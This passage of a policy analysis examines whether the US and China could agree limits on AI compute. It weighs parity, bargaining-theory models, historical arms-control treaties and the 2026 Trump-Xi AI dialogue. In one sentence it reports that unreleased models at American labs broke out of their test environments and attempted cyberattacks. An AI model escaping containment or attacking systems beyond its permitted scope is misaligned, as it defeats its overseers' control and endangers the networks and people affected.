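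But easing chip controls has not clearly achieved much either. In 2024 American officials brought technical experts to talks in Geneva, and the Chinese delegation refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, according to people familiar with the meeting. When Washington licensed the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Washington then tightened the rules on rented compute in November 2026. Because US policy has changed so often, these events are a poor test of whether a lasting concession would build trust.

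The objection about equal compute is also weaker than it sounds, because China would still have trailed the United States in compute even with the entire reported stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong. Equality would take far more chips than anyone proposes to sell. This reasoning does not extend to chipmaking tools, because Washington could not easily reverse their sale. Washington could test the trust argument without giving up much leverage by offering a limited, reversible sale of chips in return for an equally limited step by Beijing, such as admitting inspectors to one site.

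The Center for American Progress, a think tank, suggests that slowing the most advanced AI requires only mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Countries that trust each other less would still need more inspection.

### Does a close race leave enough time?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the most detailed argument that near-equality makes an agreement harder to keep. In his model, two countries stop improving their best models but keep adding chips. One country starts six months behind the other. If it cheated by improving its models while the leader did not, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes.

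The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, so a programme launched two years into the pause would catch up in under six months. The leader has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after about 19 months in Gan's main example.

A country six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither side would pay for unless the cost fell. Halving the cost would be enough for an agreement to start. Between countries that were also equal in capability, an agreement could last about a year if a cheater needed a 12-month lead for a decisive advantage, but it could not start if a six-month lead was enough.

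Gan also finds an effect that favours parity. The main example assumes that both countries have equal prospects if the agreement collapses into an open race. If the leader would expect 60% of the control instead of 50%, the country behind gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts less than three months. America's lead might well give it better than even prospects. The model therefore gives some support to both views, because similar compute makes cheating faster but less tempting if it also gives the countries similar prospects. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the ranking of the scenarios is more informative than the dates.

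### Models may draw level before chips do

Goldstein and Salib's argument was about models, where the gap between the US and China is much smaller than in chips. McGuire put the model gap at eight months in spring 2026. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, even though Washington was tightening controls as it shrank. Open models and published research help the trailing country keep up without matching the leader's hardware.

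CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab to match America's best. But if two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many times as many copies is more powerful. Washington might therefore fear a narrow gap in models, as the parity argument requires, but still hope to win because it has more chips.

In early 2025, Americans reacted to DeepSeek's model and the apparent tie with China by calling for the US to race harder, which prompted Goldstein and Salib to write their article. The reaction suggests that a narrower gap will not start negotiations by itself. It does not refute the theory, because few of those Americans thought a truce was on offer.

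Waiting for equal stocks of chips also means facing some of the dangers before there is an agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Later that year, unreleased models at American labs broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. At the time, American companies had at least seven times China's compute. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal that Gan summarises, the two governments would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and would pause in 2035. On the earlier projection, America would have at least 13 times China's compute when they signed.

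### Limits that do not need parity

Negotiators could set different limits for each country, as naval powers once did, or restrict growth instead of stocks. The table shows the effect by 2030 of some simple limits agreed at the end of 2026. The low Chinese figures assume that from 2026 China gets only chips that use Chinese-made memory, while the high figures assume that foreign chips keep arriving. As before, chips retire after five years, though under a freeze owners may replace them.

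| Limit | US in 2030, million H100e | China in 2030, million H100e | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 14–42 | 12–37× |
| Both stocks frozen | 41 | 2.6–4.4 | 9–16× |
| Each country may add 5 million a year | 46 | 12–21 | 2–4× |
| Both stay below 41 million | 41 | 14–41 | 1–3× |

An agreement that set an unequal ratio of compute would spare the US from shutting down most of its chips, but China would have to formally accept a lower rank. China might find the ratio easier to accept if the gap narrowed on a fixed schedule, although the US would be promising to give up its lead.

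Limiting both countries to the same yearly additions of compute would treat them alike and still let China catch up. It would also slow Gan's clock, because a secret programme gets faster only as its compute grows. But it would severely restrict America, whose companies could add only 20 million H100e in the four years from 2027, about 4% of what they are otherwise expected to add.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues limits how chips are used, applying the same cap on training runs to both countries. A prohibited run needs only a few hundred H100e. Both countries have far more than that, so the difference in their stocks hardly affects whether the cap is fair. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do. The weakness of a limit on use is that America would keep its extra chips and could use them if the agreement failed.

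Hardware might help enforce such a limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices built into AI chips that could require several governments' approval before a large new training run. The US and Chinese governments would each have to trust the devices in the other country's chips.

A common ceiling of 100 million H100e would not limit either country at first. America would reach it in early 2028, then have to wait while China caught up, which would take until after 2030. Washington would be tempted to leave the agreement in 2028. Another version would set no limit until China reached a certain level, then freeze both countries' compute. That would let America keep growing until the freeze, but could leave China worse off. If the level were 15 million H100e, China would reach it with foreign chips around the end of 2028, when America would have about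 200 million, so the freeze would lock in a bigger gap than today's.

An agreement to provide warning would be more modest than a cap. Daley considers one under which both countries would declare and monitor large training runs without limiting what either can build. He thinks this is plausible if both expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. China Books Review proposes a pause for defensive work whenever a new model crosses an agreed level of capability, so that others can repair their software first. The United States would observe the pause now, and China would promise to do the same if its models ever moved ahead.

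### If China stays far behind

If America had 12 to 37 times as much AI compute as China in 2030, equal limits on total compute would be no easier for the two countries to accept than they are today. China would have more reason to think a freeze would make its inferiority permanent, and America would have less to fear from an ordinary race. The arguments about fairness and the leader's willingness to stop would then mostly explain why there was no cap on total compute.

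The points about inspection and shared vulnerability could still hold without parity. China might let inspectors into its factories once foreign governments could no longer exploit what the inspectors found, even if those factories made few chips by American standards. China could also threaten America without matching its compute, and CSIS notes that, as in nuclear deterrence, it does not need parity. Even using only memory made in China, it could have about as much compute by 2030 as the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025. American labs were by then already building models that alarmed both governments a few months later. If Washington feared what China could do with that much compute, limits on dangerous training runs would have some value for both countries, however many more chips America had.

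## What do bargaining theory and past arms limits say about timing?

In bargaining theory, the chance of a deal between two rivals depends less on the size of the gap between them than on whether that gap is about to change. A leader that expects to lose ground will distrust a deal its rival could reopen later, but has good reason to want one that stops the gap from shrinking. Past arms limits match this theory only loosely. Rivals have signed limits while unequally armed, and the best-known offer of limits by a country with a monopoly on a weapon failed.

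### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that governments hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their resolve, so neither knows what the other would accept. Another is the commitment problem, which arises because no court can enforce a bargain between states, and one of them may later become strong enough to demand better terms.

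Fearon illustrates this with Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would have been worthless because Austria-Hungary would have had little choice but to accept a stronger Russia's demands. A declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it alone caused the war.

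*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of bargaining failure to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is bigger than the amount the two sides would save by not fighting.

A small model applies this to an AI race. Two countries compete for a prize worth 1. The leader wins with probability 0.9 if they race now, but 0.6 if they wait, because the rival partly catches up. Each side loses c by racing, so racing now is worth 0.9 − c to the leader and 0.1 − c to the rival. Both would do better than racing now under any deal that gave the leader a share of the prize between 0.9 − c and 0.9 + c.

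Now suppose that the rival can reopen the deal once it is stronger. Racing would then be worth 0.4 − c to the rival, so it would insist on at least that much, which leaves the leader with 0.6 + c at best. The leader therefore refuses the deal at the start if

0.9 − c > 0.6 + c, or c < 0.15

If c is 0.05, the leader races, because racing gives it 0.85 and the deal gives it at most 0.65. The rival gets 0.05, although it would have accepted 0.1. Each loses 0.05 because the rival could not make a promise that the leader would believe. In Powell's terms, the shift in power is 0.3 and the saving from a deal is 2c.

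### What would change the leader's answer?

| Assumption | Value of racing now to the leader | Most it can expect from a deal | It refuses if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival can reopen the deal | 0.9 − c | 0.6 + c | 0.15 |
| The same, but a quarter of the prize comes before the shift | 0.9 − c | 0.7 + 0.75c | 0.11 |
| The same as the first row, with a 10% risk that racing leaves both with nothing | 0.81 − c | 0.64 + c | 0.085 |
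| The same, with a 25% risk | 0.675 − c | 0.7 + c | Never refuses |
| The rival cannot reopen the deal | 0.9 − c | 0.9 + c | Never refuses |

The second row shows that if the rival lets the leader have everything until the balance changes, a slow change makes the deal more valuable.

A risk of catastrophe makes racing less attractive to the leader, but it also weakens the rival's later threat to race, so the leader can hold out for more. At a cost of 0.05 and a risk above about 15%, the leader would accept even a deal that the rival could reopen. A 6% risk would be enough if a catastrophe were as bad as winning is good, instead of leaving both with nothing. These numbers depend on both governments believing the risk is the same size.

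No outside power can hold Washington and Beijing to a deal. But Fearon points out that a rising state can make itself more trustworthy by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength. A cap on compute would do this directly, because China would agree not to acquire more chips rather than promise to behave well once it had them. If the cap kept the odds at 0.9, the leader would have no future loss to fear.

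A deal would be as feasible if one country's chance of winning a conflict were fixed at 0.9 as if it were fixed at 0.5, as long as the terms reflected that chance. The parity argument is therefore strongest when the terms have to treat both countries alike. Otherwise, parity helps because once the rival has caught up, no further shift in power is coming to obstruct a deal. An early limit could remove the same obstacle by preventing the shift.

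A deal can also create the shift it is meant to prevent. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Washington would face a similar difficulty if it offered China chipmaking tools in return for a cap. Small steps are safer. In Powell's version of this problem, a breakdown becomes certain only if one concession moves the odds by at least

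d ÷ (1 − d)

where d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If racing wasted 10% of the prize, one concession would have to move the odds by about 11 percentage points. A monthly delivery of memory would come nowhere near that, but the equipment for a whole advanced factory might.

If the balance is moving in the leader's favour, the trailing country fears waiting. Suppose the leader's odds will rise from 0.6 to 0.9. The rival can race now for 0.4 − c or accept at most 0.1 + c later, the same choice the leader faced before. On current forecasts, the American lead in compute will grow or stay about the same until 2030, so until then Beijing has more reason than Washington to fear worse terms later.

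But a country that is already far behind has less to lose by waiting. If China's odds fell from 0.1 to 0.02, it would prefer to race now only if c were below 0.04. It might do something other than race, such as attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

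### Does the winner keep the prize?

The model assumes that a country can settle the matter by racing, as some people in the industry have believed. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), host Sebastian Mallaby recalled the head of a major American lab telling him that export controls only had to slow China for three or four years, after which the race would be over. Mallaby now considers this too simple, because companies and armies take a long time to put AI to use. If he is right, a leader that races wins a temporary advantage instead of securing 0.9, and may have to bargain at 0.6 anyway. It therefore gives up less by accepting a deal.

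McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, told Mallaby why it chose export controls over managing AI jointly with China. The administration believed that America could keep a lasting lead, and it doubted that China would cooperate in good faith. McGuire thought that if the United States cooperated, it would end up "giving away our technology and then losing in the end". This is close to Fearon's commitment problem, but here cooperation itself would cause the shift in power. The belief in a lasting lead is a separate reason that doesn't involve decline, since a government sure of its lead would sign a deal only to save money or reduce the danger.

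### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because two states could agree to stay as they are and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state can let inspectors in. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, enough inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The other side would see a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal.

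Real inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. Weapons that outsiders can watch with satellites or spies avoid this problem because nobody has to be let in.

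Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Both countries would have been better off with a verified deal than with the 2003 war.

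The negotiations over medium-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show one way to verify a limit while protecting military secrets. The missiles were mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty was narrower. It grew out of an American proposal that gave inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

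Coe and Vaynman also study the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off has therefore affected some very expensive rivalries, but the 40% doesn't show how often it was the decisive obstacle, because it measures spending rather than failed negotiations and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves.

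A stricter limit on compute makes the trade-off more severe. Satellites could help enforce a cap of 10²⁷ operations on a single training run, but a cap of 10²⁴ would require inspectors inside ordinary data centres, some of which are also used for military work.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning large fleets of battleships. The United States had the industry to outbuild the others, although Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships. The three countries, with France and Italy, agreed to stop building battleships for ten years and to cap each country's total tonnage, with a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

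Japan therefore signed a treaty that made it formally inferior. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer. Japan would also probably have fallen further behind in an open race. Its decision to sign fits the model, which predicts that a trailing country will accept terms at least as good as its odds.

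The treaty needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Coe and Vaynman contrast this with aircraft and armies, which the same governments discussed but failed to limit. Aircraft factories could switch quickly between civilian and military work, so enforcing a limit would have required intrusive inspections. Britain refused these partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few weapons it had.

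The naval limits held down spending on large warships for over a decade, though navies kept building other ships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, after its politics had changed and its navy had come to resent the ratio. The case is good evidence that a trailing power can accept an unequal cap for a time, but weaker evidence that China would, given how its officials remember unequal treaties.

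### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mines. No country would have a veto over punishments for violators. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working.

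The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, destroying the bombs first and agreeing on controls afterwards. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, ten countries supported the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet participation, and it failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Both governments had a commitment problem. Moscow had to stop its programme first and trust that Washington would disarm later, when nothing would force it to. Washington, for its part, couldn't be sure when it disarmed that Moscow had nothing hidden. Inspections would also have opened the closed Soviet state to foreigners, and Moscow had fairly little to lose by refusing, since it was already working on a bomb.

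This case is the strongest evidence against the hope that a leader can use a monopoly to get limits. But it is limited evidence, because the offer would have let the United States keep its bombs until the end. A plan under which both countries gave something up at each stage might also have failed, but neither country tried one.

The years of US nuclear monopoly also test the commitment problem, because Washington could expect a large shift in power against it and did not attack. The model can explain this only if a war with the Soviet Union would have been damaging enough to deter an attack. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, puts more weight on the Truman administration's self-restraint.

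Ferguson compares the present with 1945–49 and wants an arms control agreement on AI. He accepts that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces, but thinks China should negotiate now because being behind makes it vulnerable to a pre-emptive American move. He warns that Beijing might otherwise act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, which would give it leverage over TSMC.

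Ferguson's own analogy weakens his argument on this point, because the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946 and still refused Baruch's offer, which Ferguson does not discuss. He could reply that China has more to fear because today's American government is less restrained than Truman's, but Beijing would also find a less restrained government's promises harder to believe.

He is more persuasive about what racing costs the United States. The country has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and its interest payments are projected to be double its defence budget by 2036. In the model, a higher cost of racing (c) makes the leader more willing to accept even an imperfect deal.

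### SALT I and the multiple warheads, 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement froze missile numbers for five years, according to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 land-based intercontinental missiles and 62 missile submarines, against 1,054 and 44 for the United States. According to an official Department of Defense history, the higher Soviet numbers made up for America's better technology, including more accurate missiles and more warheads.

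People who think rivals agree to arms limits once they near parity can reasonably cite the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on missile launchers. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* notes that serious negotiations began only once the Soviet Union was close to parity. But Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites. A similar proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964, when neither country could count the other's missiles well enough from space. Between 1964 and 1972 the satellites improved and the Soviet Union caught up, so comparing the two years cannot separate the effect of parity from the effect of better satellites.

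The agreement did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. This omission matters more for the debate about compute than what the agreement did limit. The United States had tested MIRVs by 1968 and deployed them from 1970, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

Some American officials wanted to give up this lead. Spiers (1970) argued in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum from March of that year, that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would best serve American security. Washington did offer to ban MIRV tests and deployment, while Moscow offered to ban production and deployment. Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The American ban would have let a country that had finished its tests keep making MIRVs, while preventing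 the other from ever testing its own. The Soviet ban would have let Moscow run the tests it still needed.

Participants disagree about whether a compromise was possible. A member of the American delegation told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the delegation had asked to add a production ban to its proposal but Washington had refused. He also said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed Moscow would have accepted a test ban, even though the United States had already tested and the Soviet Union had not. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which appear to be American talking points defending the agreement, blame Moscow for rejecting limits and refusing the inspections that a production ban needed.

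Inspections were probably not the decisive obstacle to a ban on MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk (2016) reports that an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on further flight tests without inspectors on the ground. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper, concludes that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger wanted MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviets would develop their own. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973, and its missiles were bigger than American ones and could carry more warheads.

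Both sides of the timing debate can cite the case of MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. For supporters of early limits, it shows that the United States could have stopped the technology while the Soviet Union still lacked it and outsiders could easily see a violation. Flight tests are visible from a distance, but once a missile has passed its tests, nobody can count the warheads under its nose cone without close inspection. By the time Kissinger sought Soviet concessions on MIRVs in 1973 and 1974, the best time to limit them had passed.

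Those who expect agreement only near parity can point out that the United States signed limits where the two countries were roughly level and kept the weapon in which it led. Both readings fit the record, because the United States was not willing to sign a ban at the time when one would have worked best. It might have been if Nixon and Kissinger had judged the Soviet programme correctly, since a leader that knows its advantage will be short has more reason to trade it away.

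| Limit | Balance at the time | What the countries limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States and Britain ahead of Japan | Battleships, at 5:5:3 | Held for over a decade; Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Nothing | Moscow refused; first Soviet test in 1949 |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | American lead | Nothing | Talks failed |
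| SALT I launchers, 1972 | Near parity | Numbers of missiles and submarines | Both kept to the limits while warheads multiplied |
| SALT I MIRVs, 1972 | American lead | Nothing | The Soviets soon matched them |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Soviet lead in numbers | All land-based missiles of this range | Lasted until 2019 |

The last row shows that the side that is ahead sometimes gives up more. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850.

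### How chips differ from battleships and missiles

Unlike battleships, which only navies need, the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a bank's customer service. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military use without losing its civilian value. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have made their armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but that this would probably have done too much harm to civilian life. A low cap on all AI chips would likewise make monitoring easier but harm civilian users.

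Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments have mostly given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are more horrible and more useful. This is discouraging for limits on compute, which the US and Chinese governments treat as a source of economic and military power. Lamberth and Scharre also find that limits are easier when few countries need to agree. On this count, compute is a better candidate for limits than AI software, because the United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's compute.

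Chips also improve much faster than the weapons in these cases. The SALT freeze limited the number of launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each one. A freeze on the number of AI chips would fail in the same way, because an owner that replaced H100s one for one with Nvidia's average chip of 2026 would have almost four times the compute. A limit measured in H100e would avoid this but would still not account for better memory or training methods.

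Precise definitions also invite evasion. Before the First World War, governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and during the war Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. Nvidia similarly designed the H800 and H20 around export rules that defined banned chips by their specifications. According to ChinaTalk, new capabilities took about a decade to reach the battlefield in the Cold War, while AI produces new ones every few months. Negotiators would need a way to change the limits without reopening the whole agreement, but any such procedure would bring back some of the commitment problem.

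The short life of a chip makes a freeze harder to police. During the naval treaty's ten-year pause, almost any new battleship was a violation. Chips wear out or become obsolete in about five years, so factories would have to keep making replacements, and inspectors would have to tell those replacements from extra chips.

Nixon could freeze missiles because his government owned them, but private companies own most of America's compute. They would lose money if it sat idle, so the US government would have to compel or pay them. Private ownership also lets China learn a good deal about American compute from company accounts, while the United States can learn less about China's. In the Cold War, the same imbalance led the United States to ask for inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them.

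### What can so few cases show?

Six episodes are too few to establish when limits become possible, particularly since several causes changed together. By 1987, for example, the Soviet Union had a new leader, its political leadership had come to doubt the military's case for secrecy, and negotiators had found a less revealing way to inspect a factory. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. If so, the balance of forces explains only part of the timing. Countries have agreed limits in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to a War on the Rocks article that looks beyond the American and Russian cases.

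How important parity looks also depends on which agreements count as arms control. In 1963, while the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Including that ban makes parity look less important, although it did not reduce anyone's arsenal and both countries could observe most violations from a distance. If only limits on stocks count, SALT I makes parity look more important.

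A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Limits do not always require parity, since Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage and the Soviet Union later gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A monopoly is clearly not enough to secure a limit. In all the successful limits, each country could check the other on terms it was willing to accept, a condition that neither timing argument puts first.

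The claim that Washington should act while China depends on foreign suppliers has hardly been tested, because none of these cases involved one rival controlling the other's supply of what they were limiting. The nearest precedent is the nuclear trade, in which governments have supplied reactors and fuel to countries that accepted inspections. But most of those buyers were not the supplier's main rival, and few were building a complete supply chain of their own.

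## Are Washington and Beijing negotiating limits on compute?

There is no public sign that they are. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, and according to the Americans they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of the AI measures either government has announced would limit chips, total compute or training runs. But neither government has publicly proposed such a limit, so the summits are a poor test of whether one is possible.

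### Beijing in May, Washington in September

China announced the AI dialogue first. On 19 May, a few days after Trump visited Beijing, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. The White House had published its account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), two days earlier. But it had still not formally announced the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Only Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had mentioned it, in informal remarks.

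Officials held the first session in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names the lead negotiators as Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Chinese negotiators used trade talks in 2025 to ask for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so either government could use the same channel to propose loosening those controls in exchange for limits on AI.

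Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later formalized the arrangement. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents".

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Trump prefers it to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers usually reserve the word for a future AI far more capable than any human, the kind that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is meant to prevent. So the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments are discussing a halt to superintelligence.

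The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing has not adopted it in its English-language announcements. The official Chinese list of outcomes, in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese list gives the date as "in November 2026".

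The Chinese list covers Iran, tariffs, drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but not chips or compute. The AI passage of the White House fact sheet, as quoted by The Korea Times, covers only the dialogue, the channel and the new name. Elsewhere in the fact sheet, the White House raised one American supply problem, the shortage of Chinese rare earths, but the Chinese list has no matching complaint about American chips.

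It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Korea Times had guessed in September that this was the meeting the White House meant. If so, the second exchange was part of an hour-long conversation that also had to cover Iran, Taiwan and farm exports. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session for officials.

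### The incident channel

Bessent made an AI incident channel with China his priority in the September trade talks. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Neither government has published a definition of an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

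The channel could be useful even without a limit on compute. If an AI agent from an American lab accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. A compute agreement would need a similar channel, so that one government could ask the other about a suspicious data centre before accusing it of cheating. But a government can send a warning without revealing how many chip it has or letting anyone inspect them, and those are the hard parts of a compute agreement. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first agreement to limit strategic missiles.

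### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

After the November meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

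Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day, in a CNBC interview that Reuters reported (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow much more, such as a drone that picks its own targets in a small skirmish.

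Xi's position in the Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports him as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. Xinhua did not mention military decisions. Official accounts of summits are short and selective, so the omission doesn't mean Bessent invented the understanding, but Beijing did not commit itself to his wording in that account. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

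Even if both governments accept it, the rule restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit chips. Neither country would have to slow its training runs or admit inspectors, so the rule is easy to accept whatever the balance of compute between them. It is also very hard to check, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile launch whether a person approved it.

### Is Washington offering its controls as something to trade?

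The case for an early agreement depends on Washington offering to ease its controls in return for limits. In November it tightened them instead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced the new licensing rule for overseas data centres, and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments became public the next day.

Bessent's remarks on his return suggest that he sees chips and AI safety as separate subjects. He called the H200 the most advanced chip China could buy and credited Trump with a "very firm line". He expected "proper chip restrictions" and curbs on China's remote access to chips. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to stay ahead. He did not suggest that Beijing could win looser controls by accepting limits on AI.

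He also said that few H200s had been ordered because China was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". The H200 therefore gives Washington little to bargain with, since Beijing has kept most of them out and Washington is not offering the memory and chipmaking tools that Beijing would value more. Bessent's estimate also gives Washington little reason to hurry, because a government that expects to control China's supply for many years can put off negotiating. According to the production forecasts, however, Washington's control over China's memory supply will weaken from about 2028.

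Washington has relaxed export controls in return for minerals and money, and could in principle do the same for limits on AI. After talks in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. In September 2026 Trump and Xi endorsed an extension of these terms, according to People's Daily. When Trump allowed H200 sales, the US government took a 25% tariff on the chips.

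The November rule would be convenient to trade, because officials decide each licence and can still change the terms after public comments close in January. But domestic pressure could explain why the rule was announced just before a summit as well as bargaining could. Washington was in the middle of a scandal over American chips reaching China, and Trump's cabinet was divided about how to respond, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026).

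### Has Beijing asked for relief?

Beijing has sought relief from US chip controls before. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls, and in 2025 Beijing asked Washington to ease those on HBM. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the two countries to "address each other's concerns" on trade, which could include chips, though Xinhua did not report him naming them. The published outcomes of the 2026 summits record no Chinese request for chips, memory or tools. This is weak evidence that Beijing made none, because governments usually leave out demands that the other side refused.

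Beijing has apparently dropped its condition from Geneva, whatever it asked for in private. It held AI talks in September while the controls were in force, and Xi raised AI again in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened them. So the controls have not stopped China from talking about AI, as some opponents feared they would. But China has agreed only to things that require it to give up almost nothing, and it might bring the condition back if the Americans proposed to count its chips.

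Before the September summit, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further and argued that this would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington did tighten its controls within two months of the summit.

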